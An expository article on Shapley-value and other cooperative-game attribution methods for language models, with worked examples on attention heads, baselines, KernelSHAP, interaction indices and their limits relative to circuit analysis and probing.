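# Game-theoretic explanations of language models and how they relate to circuits and probes

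## Cooperative games and the parts of a language model

Game-theoretic interpretability is a family of methods that use cooperative game theory to explain the outputs of machine-learning models, including language models. A researcher treats one output, such as the score the model gives to a particular next word, as a payoff and divides that payoff among the parts that might have produced it. The parts may be words in the prompt or components inside the network, and each part's share is its attribution. Researchers mostly divide the payoff using the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a fair way to split what a group earns together.

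The subject here is attribution, which doesn't depend on how well a model plays games. The phrase "game theory and language models" usually refers to work on strategy. *Game Theory Meets Large Language Models* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) mostly surveys models that choose moves in two-by-two games, bid in auctions or bluff at Werewolf, and training methods that borrow their objectives from game theory. Shapley attribution is a small part of the survey. In attribution, the players are words or network components, which have no aims and choose no moves. They count as players only because an experimenter can run the model with or without them.

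### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts its text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two models with downloadable weights and a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens. Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, that also carries information about the token's position. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and every layer adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, use the term residual stream for the original vector plus everything the layers have added so far.

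A layer has two stages. In the first, several attention heads work in parallel, each moving information from earlier token positions to later ones. A head computes a small vector from the residual stream at each position up to and including the current one. It averages these vectors, giving more weight to positions that better match the current one, and adds a linear transformation of the average to the stream at the current position. In the prompt "The Colosseum is in", a head could bring information about the Colosseum to the position of "in". The second stage, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), transforms the residual stream vector at each position separately.

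Heads in the same layer do not depend on one another's outputs, so their contributions simply add. *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (2024) writes this as a formula. If h_ij is the jth head of layer i, and if one leaves out a normalization step, the attention stage turns the stream x_i into

$$x_{i+1} = x_i + \sum_j h_{ij}(x_i).$$

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a matrix to get one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A token with a higher logit is more probable as the next token. On the Colosseum prompt, an example from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), a model that has learned the answer gives "Rome" a higher logit than "Paris". The difference between these two logits is a convenient single number to explain.

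Much of the research uses GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019. It has 12 layers of 12 heads, 144 in all, and *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) gives the width of its residual stream as 768 numbers per position. The larger gpt-oss model has 36 layers of 64 heads, 2,304 in all, and a residual stream 2,880 numbers wide. Each of its layers has 128 smaller MLPs, called experts, instead of a single MLP, and the model uses four of them for each token.

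The effect of one attention head in a transformer can depend on what the other heads have added to the residual stream, because later layers apply nonlinear functions to the sum. For example, two heads may supply the same fact, or a later component may depend on a different fact from each. This makes attribution harder than in a purely additive model, where a head's share would be whatever it added to the logit. Cooperative game theory studies how to divide a joint product when the individual contributions do not simply add up.

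### Players, coalitions and payoffs

Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, divides game theory into two branches. The non-cooperative branch analyses what individual players will do, given that they keep agreements only when it suits them. The cooperative branch takes as given what every group of players could obtain, and is used to work out what each player should receive, without modelling their strategies. Both branches have been applied to transformers. *Multi-Head Attention Is a Multi-Player Game* (2026) uses the non-cooperative approach to explain redundancy among heads as free-riding, whereas attribution belongs to the cooperative branch.

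A cooperative game is a set N of n players together with a value function v, which assigns a number v(S) to every subset S of N. These subsets are called coalitions. In a parliament, for example, v(S) could be 1 if the parties in S together hold a majority and 0 otherwise.

To turn a language model into such a game, a researcher has to choose which parts are the players, which output is the payoff, and what replaces an absent player, called the baseline. Then v(S) is the payoff when the players in S keep their normal state and the baseline replaces all the others. *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to the words of a prompt, to attention heads, and to training examples. For training examples, each new coalition requires retraining a model.

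The baseline for a word may be a neutral mask token. For a head, Heimersheim and Nanda list zeros, the head's average output over a dataset, and its output on another prompt. They generally recommend using another prompt. Zero has no special meaning for a head, and a well-chosen second prompt makes the comparison precise. For example, "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, so the payoff identifies the parts of the model that deal with the landmark.

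These choices matter more than the division that follows them. Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025), in *Beyond Shapley Values*, argue that no division rule can repair a badly chosen value function. In their example, a model computes X₁ + X₂ and ignores a third input, X₃, which is correlated with X₁. The payoff of a coalition is the share of the output's variance that its members predict. X₃ receives some credit because knowing it helps predict X₁. With a correlation of ρ, its Shapley value is ρ²/4, or 0.16 when ρ is 0.8. The calculation is correct, but the payoff measures what predicts the output, so the result would mislead a reader who wanted to know what the model uses.

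### The Shapley value

Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes the value as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition that forms at random. Suppose the players enter a room one at a time, with every order equally likely. A player's marginal contribution is the payoff just after it enters minus the payoff just before. The average of this difference over all n! orders is the Shapley value. If one groups the orders by who is already in the room, the average becomes

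$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The fraction is the proportion of orderings of the players in which exactly the members of S precede player i. With three players, it is 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each coalition containing one other player, and 1/3 for the coalition containing both, so every coalition size has the same total weight.

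Serrano calculates the Shapley value for a parliament of 100 seats in which 51 votes pass a law. One party has 35 seats and five others have 13 each. If the parties join a coalition one at a time, the large party turns it from losing to winning only when it joins third or fourth. This happens in a third of the possible orders, so the large party's value is 1/3 and each small party's is 2/15, close to their shares of the seats. But if two parties have 48 seats each and four have one seat each, every one-seat party gets 1/10, ten times its share of the seats. The value depends on what a player changes rather than on its size, so an attention head that adds only a small vector to the residual stream can still have a large value.

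Shapley justified this particular average with axioms. In today's usual wording there are four:

- Efficiency: the shares sum to v(N) − v(∅), the whole difference between the payoff with every player present and the payoff with every player at baseline.
- Symmetry: two players that make the same difference to every coalition get equal shares.
- Null player: a player that never changes the payoff gets zero.
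- Linearity: if a payoff is a weighted sum of two others, each player's share is the same weighted sum of its shares in the two games.

Linearity lets a researcher subtract the attributions for "Paris" from those for "Rome" to get the attributions for the logit difference. Shapley proved that only one rule satisfies all four conditions. Serrano finds it surprising that this rule uses marginal contributions, since the conditions hardly mention them.

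It is unclear how much the axioms matter for explaining a model. Serrano already regards additivity, the core of linearity, as a mathematical convenience and the axiom with the least ethical content. Il Idrissi and colleagues go further, arguing that efficiency is the critical property for interpretability because it ties the shares to the quantity under study. They have a point about fairness, since an attention head isn't owed a share of the credit. But they may be too quick to dismiss the null player axiom, because an explanation that gave credit to a part with no effect on anything would be a bad one, regardless of fairness.

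The value also takes a lot of computation. Calculating it exactly requires v for all 2ⁿ coalitions, which for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small means about 2 × 10⁴³ runs of the model. In practice, researchers estimate it by sampling coalitions. In *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026) attribute the answers of models that take both images and text, and they note that an accurate estimate can still take thousands of runs for a single input.

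### Two heads

A game with two players is small enough to calculate by hand. The players here are heads A and B, and the payoff is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it does not. If either head is enough because both supply the same fact, they form an OR gate. If the answer needs a different fact from each head, they form an AND gate. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds a third type, the ADDER, in which the heads' contributions sum. To include it, the payoff must also be allowed to take the value 1/2.

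| Heads present | OR | AND | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| B only | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 |

We can score head A by adding it to a model in which both heads are at baseline, which gives v({A}) − v(∅), or by removing it from the full model, which gives v({A, B}) − v({B}). Two players can enter in only two orders, so head A's Shapley value is the average of these two scores.

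| Score of head A | OR | AND | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding it first | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 1/2 |
| Removing it from the full model | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1/2 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

By symmetry, head B has the same scores. Someone who only removed heads one at a time from the full model would conclude that neither matters in the OR case, and only adding them one at a time to the empty model would lead to the same conclusion in the AND case. Heimersheim and Nanda make this point about activation patching, which replaces a component's activation with the one it had on another prompt. Restoring one component at a time in a corrupted run finds both inputs of an OR gate but misses both inputs of an AND gate. Corrupting one component at a time in a clean run does the reverse. Chen and colleagues derive the same rule for the two gates and add that both procedures find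 the inputs of an ADDER.

Real models show the same split. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) ranked the attention heads of several models by each procedure. The two rankings were nearly identical on a subject-verb agreement task, with a rank correlation of 0.996. The correlation was 0.15 on a task where GPT-2 medium has to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names.

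The Shapley value avoids both problems, as a slightly larger game shows. Shapley's 1967 paper describes a market in which a left and a right glove together sell for a dollar and a single glove is worthless. With one owner of each kind, the game is an AND gate, and each owner gets 50 cents. If a second owner brings another right glove, the left glove's owner gets about 67 cents and the other two get about 17 each. In a language model, the left glove corresponds to a head that the answer requires, and the right gloves to two heads that can replace each other. Adding any one of the three heads first scores 0. Removing one from the full set scores 1 for the required head and 0 for each of the other two, as if they did nothing. Of the three measures, only the Shapley value credits all three heads, and it gives the required head the most.

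Every entry in the bottom row of the second table is 1/2, because efficiency and symmetry require two interchangeable players to split a payoff of 1 equally. The drawback is that a reader who knows only these scores cannot predict what happens if one head fails. The full payoff remains in the OR case, none in the AND case and half in the ADDER case. The three cases differ in the dividend of the pair, the part of the joint payoff that neither head accounts for alone, which is −1 for OR, +1 for AND and 0 for ADDER.

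### Dependence and mechanism

Circuit analysis and probing examine a model's internals more directly. A circuit is a subgraph of the model's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as the grammatical number of a noun, from the model's internal activations. Researchers use both to study the model's mechanism, meaning the intermediate quantities it computes, where it holds them, and how it produces each from earlier ones. A value function instead describes how the payoff changes when players are added or removed.

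The OR gate shows that two models can have the same payoffs but compute the answer differently. In one model, heads A and B both copy the answer on every run, and the extra copy has no effect in later layers. In the other, B copies the answer only when A is missing. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads of this kind, although those in real models only partly compensate for the missing head. In the idealized case, both models have the payoffs 0, 1, 1, 1, so every score computed from v, including the dividends, is the same for both. Telling them apart requires looking at what B does while A is working, or choosing players smaller than whole heads. The central question about game-theoretic explanations is therefore whether an attribution, with well-chosen players and payoffs, shows how a model computes its answer or only what the answer depends on.

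## What the Shapley value of a word measures

To compute the Shapley value of a word, one must first decide how to turn the prompt into a game. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) uses prompts that list a patient's symptoms and ask for the most likely disease. Each symptom is a player, and a coalition's prompt lists only the symptoms in that coalition. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini answers the full prompt and the shortened ones, and a coalition's payoff is the similarity between its answer and the full prompt's answer. A small separate model turns both answers into vectors, and the similarity is the cosine of the angle between them.

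A symptom's Shapley value measures something different under a different payoff. If the payoff is the log probability of the original answer, summed over its tokens, the value measures how much the symptom raises the model's confidence in that answer, even if the model would give the same answer without it. If the payoff is the difference between the logits of two diseases, the value measures how much the symptom favours one over the other. If the payoff is similarity, the value measures how much the symptom changes the text, which may include changes of wording that leave the diagnosis the same.

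The choice of players also affects the scores. Suppose the payoff is 1 if the model has both of two words and 0 otherwise, so each word gets 1/2. Now suppose the players are tokens, and the first word consists of two. If the model needs both tokens to recognize the word, all three players are indispensable and get 1/3 each, so the first word gets 2/3. If either token is enough, the game is the glove market again. The first word's two tokens get 1/6 each, so the word gets only 1/3. The model's response to half a word therefore affects the credit for whole words. Anyone interested in words or sentences can avoid this by adding and removing all the tokens of a word or sentence together.

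### Avoiding 2ⁿ runs

A prompt of 20 words has 1,048,576 coalitions. The simplest way to estimate the Shapley values is to draw random orders of the words, add the words one at a time in each order, and average each word's marginal contributions. Each order gives one contribution per word, so a hundred orders take about 2,000 runs.

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, turns the problem into a regression. It looks for scores φ whose sums come as close as possible to the payoffs of the coalitions, by minimizing

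$$\sum_{S} \pi(S)\Bigl[v(S)-v(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Bigr]^2, \qquad \pi(S)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)},$$

subject to efficiency. The outer sum runs over all coalitions except the empty and the full one. With ten players, a coalition of one or nine has weight 1/10 and a coalition of five has weight 1/700. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights the best-fitting scores are exactly the Shapley values. In practice, KernelSHAP samples coalitions and fits the scores to those.

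The best additive fit may still be poor. For the OR and AND gates, the regression gives each player 1/2, so it predicts a payoff of 1/2 for either player alone. The actual payoff is 1 for OR and 0 for AND. Interaction indices, which the next section covers, describe what the additive fit leaves out.

### Language bias in vision-language models

Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues applied KernelSHAP to models that answer questions about images. Such a model may call a banana yellow when the picture shows one of another colour, because bananas in its training text are usually yellow. The players in this study are the tokens of the question and blocks of the image, while the instructions on how to answer stay in place throughout. Let p_LM be the model's probabilities for the possible answers when it gets only the text, and p_S its probabilities when the players in S are present. The payoff is

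$$v(S)=\mathrm{KL}(p_{\mathrm{LM}}\,\|\,p_\varnothing)-\mathrm{KL}(p_{\mathrm{LM}}\,\|\,p_S),$$

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the second distribution is from the first. A player with a positive score moves the model toward the answer it would give without looking. The study's bias score for a question is the average score of the question's tokens, with a deduction when the image blocks on average pull the other way.

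The main test used VLind-Bench-LP, a benchmark whose images contradict common sense. Nine models judged statements about the images as true or false, giving 7,578 answers. The models were correct on 96% of the tenth of answers with the lowest bias scores and 15% of the tenth with the highest. A randomly chosen wrong answer had a higher bias score than a randomly chosen correct one 83.5% of the time. For one of the models, Qwen3-VL-8B, this figure was only 63% to 64% on two sets of ordinary images, probably because more of the errors there had causes other than bias.

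These results depend heavily on the payoff. On this benchmark the text-only answer is usually wrong, so moving toward it mostly means moving toward an error. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues also tried a payoff based on the correct answer, and it separated right from wrong answers equally well on a validation set. Because the Shapley value satisfies efficiency, the players' scores sum to v(N), which depends on how close the model's final answer is to the text-only one. This total takes only three runs to compute, and it may account for much of the result regardless of how the Shapley value divides it among the players.

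Adding the bias score as a penalty during fine-tuning raised accuracy on the benchmark by an average of 4.5 percentage points over the same training without it, with gains for seven of eight models. In another experiment, an automated search tried different opening instructions for each of the 374 questions that Qwen3-VL-8B had got wrong, and kept the one with the lowest bias score. This corrected 113 answers, whereas a fixed neutral instruction corrected seven. The search had an advantage because it made many more attempts. Each question also had only two possible answers, so any change to a wrong answer corrected it.

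Computing the scores with 1,500 coalitions took 23 seconds per question. With 200 it took about three seconds, and the bias scores correlated at more than 0.99 with those from 1,500. A second network, trained to predict the scores from the model's internal activations, took 0.13 seconds and came almost as close. Sampling error therefore seems manageable, at least for a summary of this kind. The baseline is harder to deal with, because more computation doesn't remove its effect.

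### What replaces an absent word

Suppose a model computes f = x₁ AND x₂, and we want to explain its output of 1 at the input (1, 1). An absent input takes its value from the baseline. The table compares two baselines for the same formula and weights.

| Inputs present | Baseline (0, 0) | Baseline (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | f(0, 0) = 0 | f(0, 1) = 0 |
| x₁ only | f(1, 0) = 0 | f(1, 1) = 1 |
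| x₂ only | f(0, 1) = 0 | f(0, 1) = 0 |
| Both | f(1, 1) = 1 | f(1, 1) = 1 |
| **Shapley value of x₁** | 1/2 | 1 |
| **Shapley value of x₂** | 1/2 | 0 |

With the second baseline, x₂ has the value 1 whether it is present or absent, so it never changes the output and gets no credit. The model's output still depends on x₂, since f(1, 0) is 0.

The score of a word in a prompt also depends on the baseline, so no single set of scores is the true one. If "The Louvre is in" is the baseline for "The Colosseum is in", the words "The", "is" and "in" must all score zero because they are the same in both prompts, although the model may well need "is in" to predict a city. If the baseline is a row of mask tokens, these words can have nonzero scores. The first set of scores explains why the model predicts "Rome" more strongly after the Colosseum prompt than after the Louvre prompt, and the second explains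 why it predicts "Rome" more strongly than it would after the masks.

Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues tested how much the choice of removal method matters by comparing six ways of removing players, using 100 questions and a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-4B. The mean bias score was −0.33 when they prevented the model from attending to absent tokens and −0.61 when they replaced those tokens with an average token vector. For wrong answers, the mean changed from +0.18 to −0.15, so the two methods support opposite conclusions about whether the model leaned toward its text-only answer when it made mistakes. However, the ranking of the questions by bias score hardly changed, with rank correlations of at least 0.947 between the first method and each of the others. Comparing scores between prompts may therefore be safer than interpreting the sign or size of a single score.

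Removing every image block should have the same effect as not supplying an image, which also gave this study a way to check its baselines. Blocking attention came closest to matching the result with no image. The same check doesn't work for a single word in a sentence, because deleting it changes the grammar and the positions of the words after it.

### Words that predict one another

A researcher can average the output over many possible values of the absent inputs instead of using one fixed baseline. Interventional removal draws these values without regard to the inputs that are present, while conditional removal draws values that are likely given those inputs.

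*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows the difference between interventional and conditional removal with a model that has two inputs and returns the first, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. In the data, both inputs are 0 half of the time and both are 1 the other half. At the input (1, 1) the output is 1 and the average output is 1/2, so there is 1/2 to divide between the inputs. Under interventional removal, knowing x₂ leaves the expected output at 1/2, so the Shapley values are 1/2 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. Under conditional removal, x₂ determines x₁, so knowing either input alone raises the expected output to 1. Each input therefore gets 1/4, even though the model doesn't use x₂.

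This is consistent with the null player axiom, because the axiom applies to the game, not the model, and x₂ does change the payoff in the conditional game. Janzing and colleagues conclude that interventional removal is the right choice, because a program's inputs cause its output and the effect of a cause is what happens when one sets it. They add that Lundberg and Lee's software was better than the theory behind it, because it used interventional removal to approximate the conditional removal in their definition.

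Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) argue in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that interventional and conditional removal both have serious problems. Interventional removal creates inputs that were not in the training data. If a third input is always the product of the first two, for example, replacing it alone produces an impossible combination, and the scores then depend on how the model extrapolates. They cite work by Slack and colleagues, who exploited this by building models that discriminate on real data but appear fair in KernelSHAP's scores, because the models behave differently on the artificial inputs KernelSHAP creates. Conditional removal avoids impossible inputs but requires a model of the data for every subset of the inputs. It also makes the scores depend on whether the players include an exact copy of another input,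 even if the output stays the same.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third rule, which sets the present inputs and lets them affect the absent ones wherever there is a causal link, so an input also gets credit for its indirect effects. This requires knowing the causal links.

Most work on prompts uses interventional removal, such as masking or deleting words, and so runs the model on broken text. A second language model could instead fill the gaps with plausible words. But if "Eiffel" is present and "Tower" is absent, the second model will write "Tower", and "Eiffel" will get credit for both. Janzing and colleagues' argument for interventional removal is convincing when the question is which words the model uses, though some of the payoffs come from text nobody would write.

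### What a score lets one predict

People often assume that increasing an input with a positive score would increase the output, and that an input with a score of zero has no effect. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2024) shows that such inferences can be no better than guessing. It cites a study of clinical trials in which researchers inferred from near-zero Shapley values that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on survival.

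A model with a single input shows why. If the input is 1 and the baseline is 0, efficiency alone fixes the input's score at f(1) − f(0). Suppose one model computes f(x) = x, while the output of another rises from 0 at x = 0 to 2 at x = 1/2, then falls to 1 at x = 1. The input gets a score of 1 in both models, but just below x = 1, a small increase in x raises the first model's output and lowers the second's.

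The general proof uses the same idea. Given any behaviour of the model near the input of interest, and any number, one can bend the function further away until the score equals that number. It follows that a score can't distinguish between two hypotheses about what the model does nearby. If specificity is the chance of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity the chance of rejecting it when the second is true, then for the least favourable models

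$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1,$$

and a coin flip achieves a sum of 1 as well.

The theorem covers every method that satisfies efficiency and a form of linearity. It assumes that inputs vary continuously or take more than a few values, and that the baseline reaches beyond the neighbourhood in question. The class of possible models must include functions made of a few linear pieces, as the class of neural networks does. The theorem also assumes that the user knows nothing about the model except the score.

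This is a worst-case result, and Shapley scores might do better on real models, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They used scores to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. Shapley scores were close to random guessing in almost every case. Simple gradients, which measure the slope of the model at the input, sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did well on images. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what one wants to know and then testing it directly by running the model on inputs chosen for that question. This always works in principle but may take many runs. In their example, checking whether a model responds to a patch of ten pixels takes about 20,000.

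*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) calls the theorem unsurprising, on the grounds that nobody expects a linear summary to capture a highly nonlinear model. But a single bend in the curve was enough in the example above, so the model doesn't have to be highly nonlinear. The paper also proves another negative result, for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, and usefully adds a proof that scores for groups of inputs can succeed where scores for single inputs fail. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves, using the proof checker Lean, that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete. That result concerns sets of models that perform equally well but rely on different inputs, so it is less relevant to explaining one fixed language model.

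The theorem does not apply directly to words, because a word is either present or absent and so has no neighbourhood. But the OR and AND gates showed that we cannot infer the effect of removing a player from its Shapley value. To test how removing a word affects the answer, we can delete it and run the model once more, which takes much less computation than the direct test for pixels.

### Random answers

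So far, every coalition has had a definite payoff, as it does when the payoff is a logit. But chatbots usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Naudot and colleagues studied how this affects the axioms, leaving out linearity because they never combine games. Their results for four methods follow.

| Method | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null player |
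|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, new answer at every use | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shapley value, one stored answer per coalition | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shapley value within a sliding window of neighbouring players | No | No | Yes |
| Leave-one-out, removing each player from the full prompt | No | Yes | Yes |

Efficiency normally holds because, in every order, the payoff of each intermediate coalition is added once and subtracted once, and the two cancel. If the model generates a new answer each time the payoff is computed, the two values may differ and leave a remainder.

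The two "Yes" entries in the first row mean that the axioms hold for the effects the experimenter observed, not necessarily for the model itself. A symptom gets a score of zero if adding it to a coalition never changes the observed result, and two symptoms get equal scores if their observed effects are equal. When the model's answers are random, even a symptom with no effect on the model will almost certainly seem to make some difference, so its score will usually not be zero.

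Storing the first answer for each coalition and reusing it restores all three axioms and saves computation. But the scores then describe only one random set of answers and, as Naudot and colleagues note, may make the model look more predictable than it is. Averaging several answers per coalition reduces the noise, and storing the averages would also restore the efficiency axiom. If the model's probabilities are available, using them as the payoff is simpler, since they don't depend on which tokens are sampled.

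### Attention flow

The weights in a head's average, called attention weights, are easy to read off a model, and many researchers have used them to explain outputs. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, studied a variant called attention flow. It treats the model as a network of pipes, where each attention weight is the capacity of a pipe between two positions in neighbouring layers, and computes the largest flow from the input to the top. The players are tokens in a single layer, and the payoff of a coalition is the flow that passes through its members. They argued that each token's share of the flow is its Shapley value, and that attention flow therefore has all the guarantees of the axioms.

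Their proof assumes that blocking one token leaves the flow through the others unchanged. Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022) point out in *Attention Flows for General Transformers* that tokens can compete for capacity higher up in the network. Suppose two tokens can each send 0.5 to a position that can pass on only 0.5. The maximum flow is 0.5 with either token alone or with both. This is an OR gate again, and each token's Shapley value is 0.25. But a maximum-flow algorithm may send all the flow through one token, which violates symmetry.

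Metzger and colleagues repair the result by computing a separate flow for each token and defining a coalition's payoff as the sum of its members' flows. Each flow is then a Shapley value, but they acknowledge that this is trivial. The same construction works for any list of numbers, so even random numbers can satisfy all the axioms. If v(S) is the sum of the numbers belonging to the members of S, each player adds its own number to every coalition it joins, and that number is its Shapley value. This additive game is also a counterexample to Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's claim that raw attention weights cannot be Shapley values of any game. Their proof only considers payoffs that measure total attention.

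The usefulness of the Shapley value therefore depends on whether the payoff is worth explaining. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky say that total flow reflects the model's confidence but not whether its prediction is correct. Even the link to confidence is doubtful, because attention weights are only part of the computation. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) observes that attention weights leave out the vectors that the heads move and everything the MLPs do. A token can therefore receive a lot of attention but have little effect on the output.

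Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, are more explicit about this problem. To avoid running the model on every coalition, they multiply each attention weight by the slope of the output with respect to that weight, set negative slopes to zero and build payoffs from the results. They call this a proxy game and say that its Shapley values describe the model only to the extent that the proxy does. In their first version, the payoff is again a simple sum, so the Shapley values are just the numbers being added.

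Payoffs based on the model's output avoid this problem, but they don't show the steps between input and output. You et al. compare two networks that both compute x₁x₂x₃. One multiplies the first two inputs first, and the other the last two. Layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the output back through the network and splits it at each step, gives the inputs 2, 3 and 4 scores of 6, 6 and 12 in the first network and 12, 6 and 6 in the second. With zero as the baseline, their Shapley values are 8, 8 and 8 in both. An input's Shapley value depends only on the function the network computes, so it cannot show the order in which the network combined its inputs. Relevance propagation does reflect the order, but its rule of splitting each product in half is a convention.

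## Interactions among words and how they are computed

Shapley values assign one number to each word, so they cannot show that two words act together. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a film review with the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Suppose the players are "never" and "fails", the other words are always present, and the payoff is a model's score for positive sentiment. With made-up numbers, the payoff is 0 without either word, −2 with only one of them and 2 with both. Each word changes the payoff by −2 if it joins first and by +4 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is the average, 1. Both words look mildly positive, although either one alone makes the score negative.

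### Dividends

The dividend, introduced earlier for two heads, extends to a coalition of any size as the part of its payoff that no smaller subset accounts for. The usual name is Harsanyi dividend, after the economist John Harsanyi. The formula is

$$d(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(T).$$

The dividend is v({A}) − v(∅) for a single player and v({A, B}) − v({A}) − v({B}) + v(∅) for a pair. In the review, "never" and "fails" each have a dividend of −2, and the pair has a dividend of 2 + 2 + 2 + 0 = 6. The dividends describe the sentence better than two Shapley values of 1 because they show that each word is negative alone and that the two together reverse the meaning.

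The dividend of the empty coalition is its payoff, v(∅). The dividend of any larger coalition is its payoff minus the dividends of all its proper subsets. The dividends of a coalition and all its subsets therefore add up to its payoff, so the 2ⁿ dividends together contain the same information as v.

The Shapley value splits each dividend equally among the members of its coalition:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{d(S)}{|S|}.$$

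In a game whose value is d(S) when every member of S is present and 0 otherwise, the last member of S to be added contributes all of d(S). Each member is last in the same fraction of orders, so each gets an equal share of d(S). Every game is a sum of such games and the Shapley value is linear, so a word's Shapley value is the sum of its shares. For "never", this gives −2 + 6/2 = 1.

The two-head games from earlier show what the equal split hides.

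| | OR | AND | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend of head A | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Dividend of head B | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Dividend of the pair | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Shapley value of each head** | 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 | 0 + 1/2 = 1/2 | 1/2 + 0 = 1/2 |

A negative dividend means that the players' contributions overlap, and a positive dividend means that the players need each other. In the glove market, the left glove has a dividend of 1 with each of the two right gloves, and the set of all three gloves has a dividend of −1 because the second right glove adds nothing. The left glove's Shapley value is 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3.

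Chang, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Rethinking Shapley Value for Negative Interactions in Non-Convex Games*, regard the effect of redundancy on the Shapley value as a defect. They rewrite the value as what a player adds on its own plus a weighted sum of its interactions with each other player, so redundancy lowers it. In one of their examples, four players can supply 6, 6, 6 and 7, and four others can supply 1, 1, 1 and 4. The payoff is the largest amount from the first group plus the largest from the second. The player with 7 gets a Shapley value of 2.5, and the player with 4 gets 3.25.

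Chang and colleagues propose dropping the negative interactions, which raises the two scores to 7 and 4. But the original scores are reasonable for measuring what the full group would lose without each player, since it loses only 1 without the player with 7 and 3 without the player with 4. The new rule also no longer satisfies efficiency. In the two-head games, it gives each head 1 for OR and 1/2 for both AND and ADDER, so it still doesn't distinguish AND from ADDER. Reporting the dividends avoids the problem without changing how to divide them.

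### Scores for pairs

Since the number of dividends doubles with each added word, researchers often report scores only for pairs. A pair's dividend describes how the two words interact when all other words are absent, which is rarely the situation researchers care about. An interaction index also includes a share of the dividends of larger coalitions that contain the pair.

The Shapley interaction index for players i and j averages the second difference v(C ∪ {i, j}) − v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C ∪ {j}) + v(C) over the coalitions C of other players, giving every size of C the same total weight. The Shapley-Taylor index scores coalitions only up to a chosen size, called the maximum order. It scores each coalition below that size by its dividend, and it divides the dividend of each larger coalition equally among that coalition's subsets of the maximum size. Faith-Shap also has a maximum order, and it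 extends the KernelSHAP regression from single players to coalitions, using the same weights.

With a maximum order of two, the general formulas that Kang and colleagues list reduce to these scores for a pair:

$$\text{Shapley interaction}=\sum_{T\supseteq\{i,j\}}\frac{d(T)}{|T|-1},\qquad \text{Shapley-Taylor}=\sum_{T\supseteq\{i,j\}}\frac{2\,d(T)}{|T|(|T|-1)},$$

$$\text{Faith-Shap}=\sum_{T\supseteq\{i,j\}}\frac{6\,d(T)}{|T|(|T|+1)}.$$

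The three indices agree when no dividend involves more than two players. Otherwise they can differ, as in the following game based on parity. Suppose a model takes three bits and returns 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. We explain an input whose output is 1, such as (1, 0, 0), and replace each absent bit with a random value. If any bit is absent, the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the payoff is 1/2. If all three are present, the payoff is 1. Apart from the empty coalition's dividend, the only nonzero dividend is therefore the triple's, which is 1/2.

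| Method | Each bit | Each pair | The triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Shapley value | 1/6 | | |
| Shapley interaction index | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Shapley-Taylor, maximum order 2 | 0 | 1/6 | |
| Faith-Shap, maximum order 2 | −1/12 | 1/4 | |
| Shapley-Taylor or Faith-Shap, maximum order 3 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

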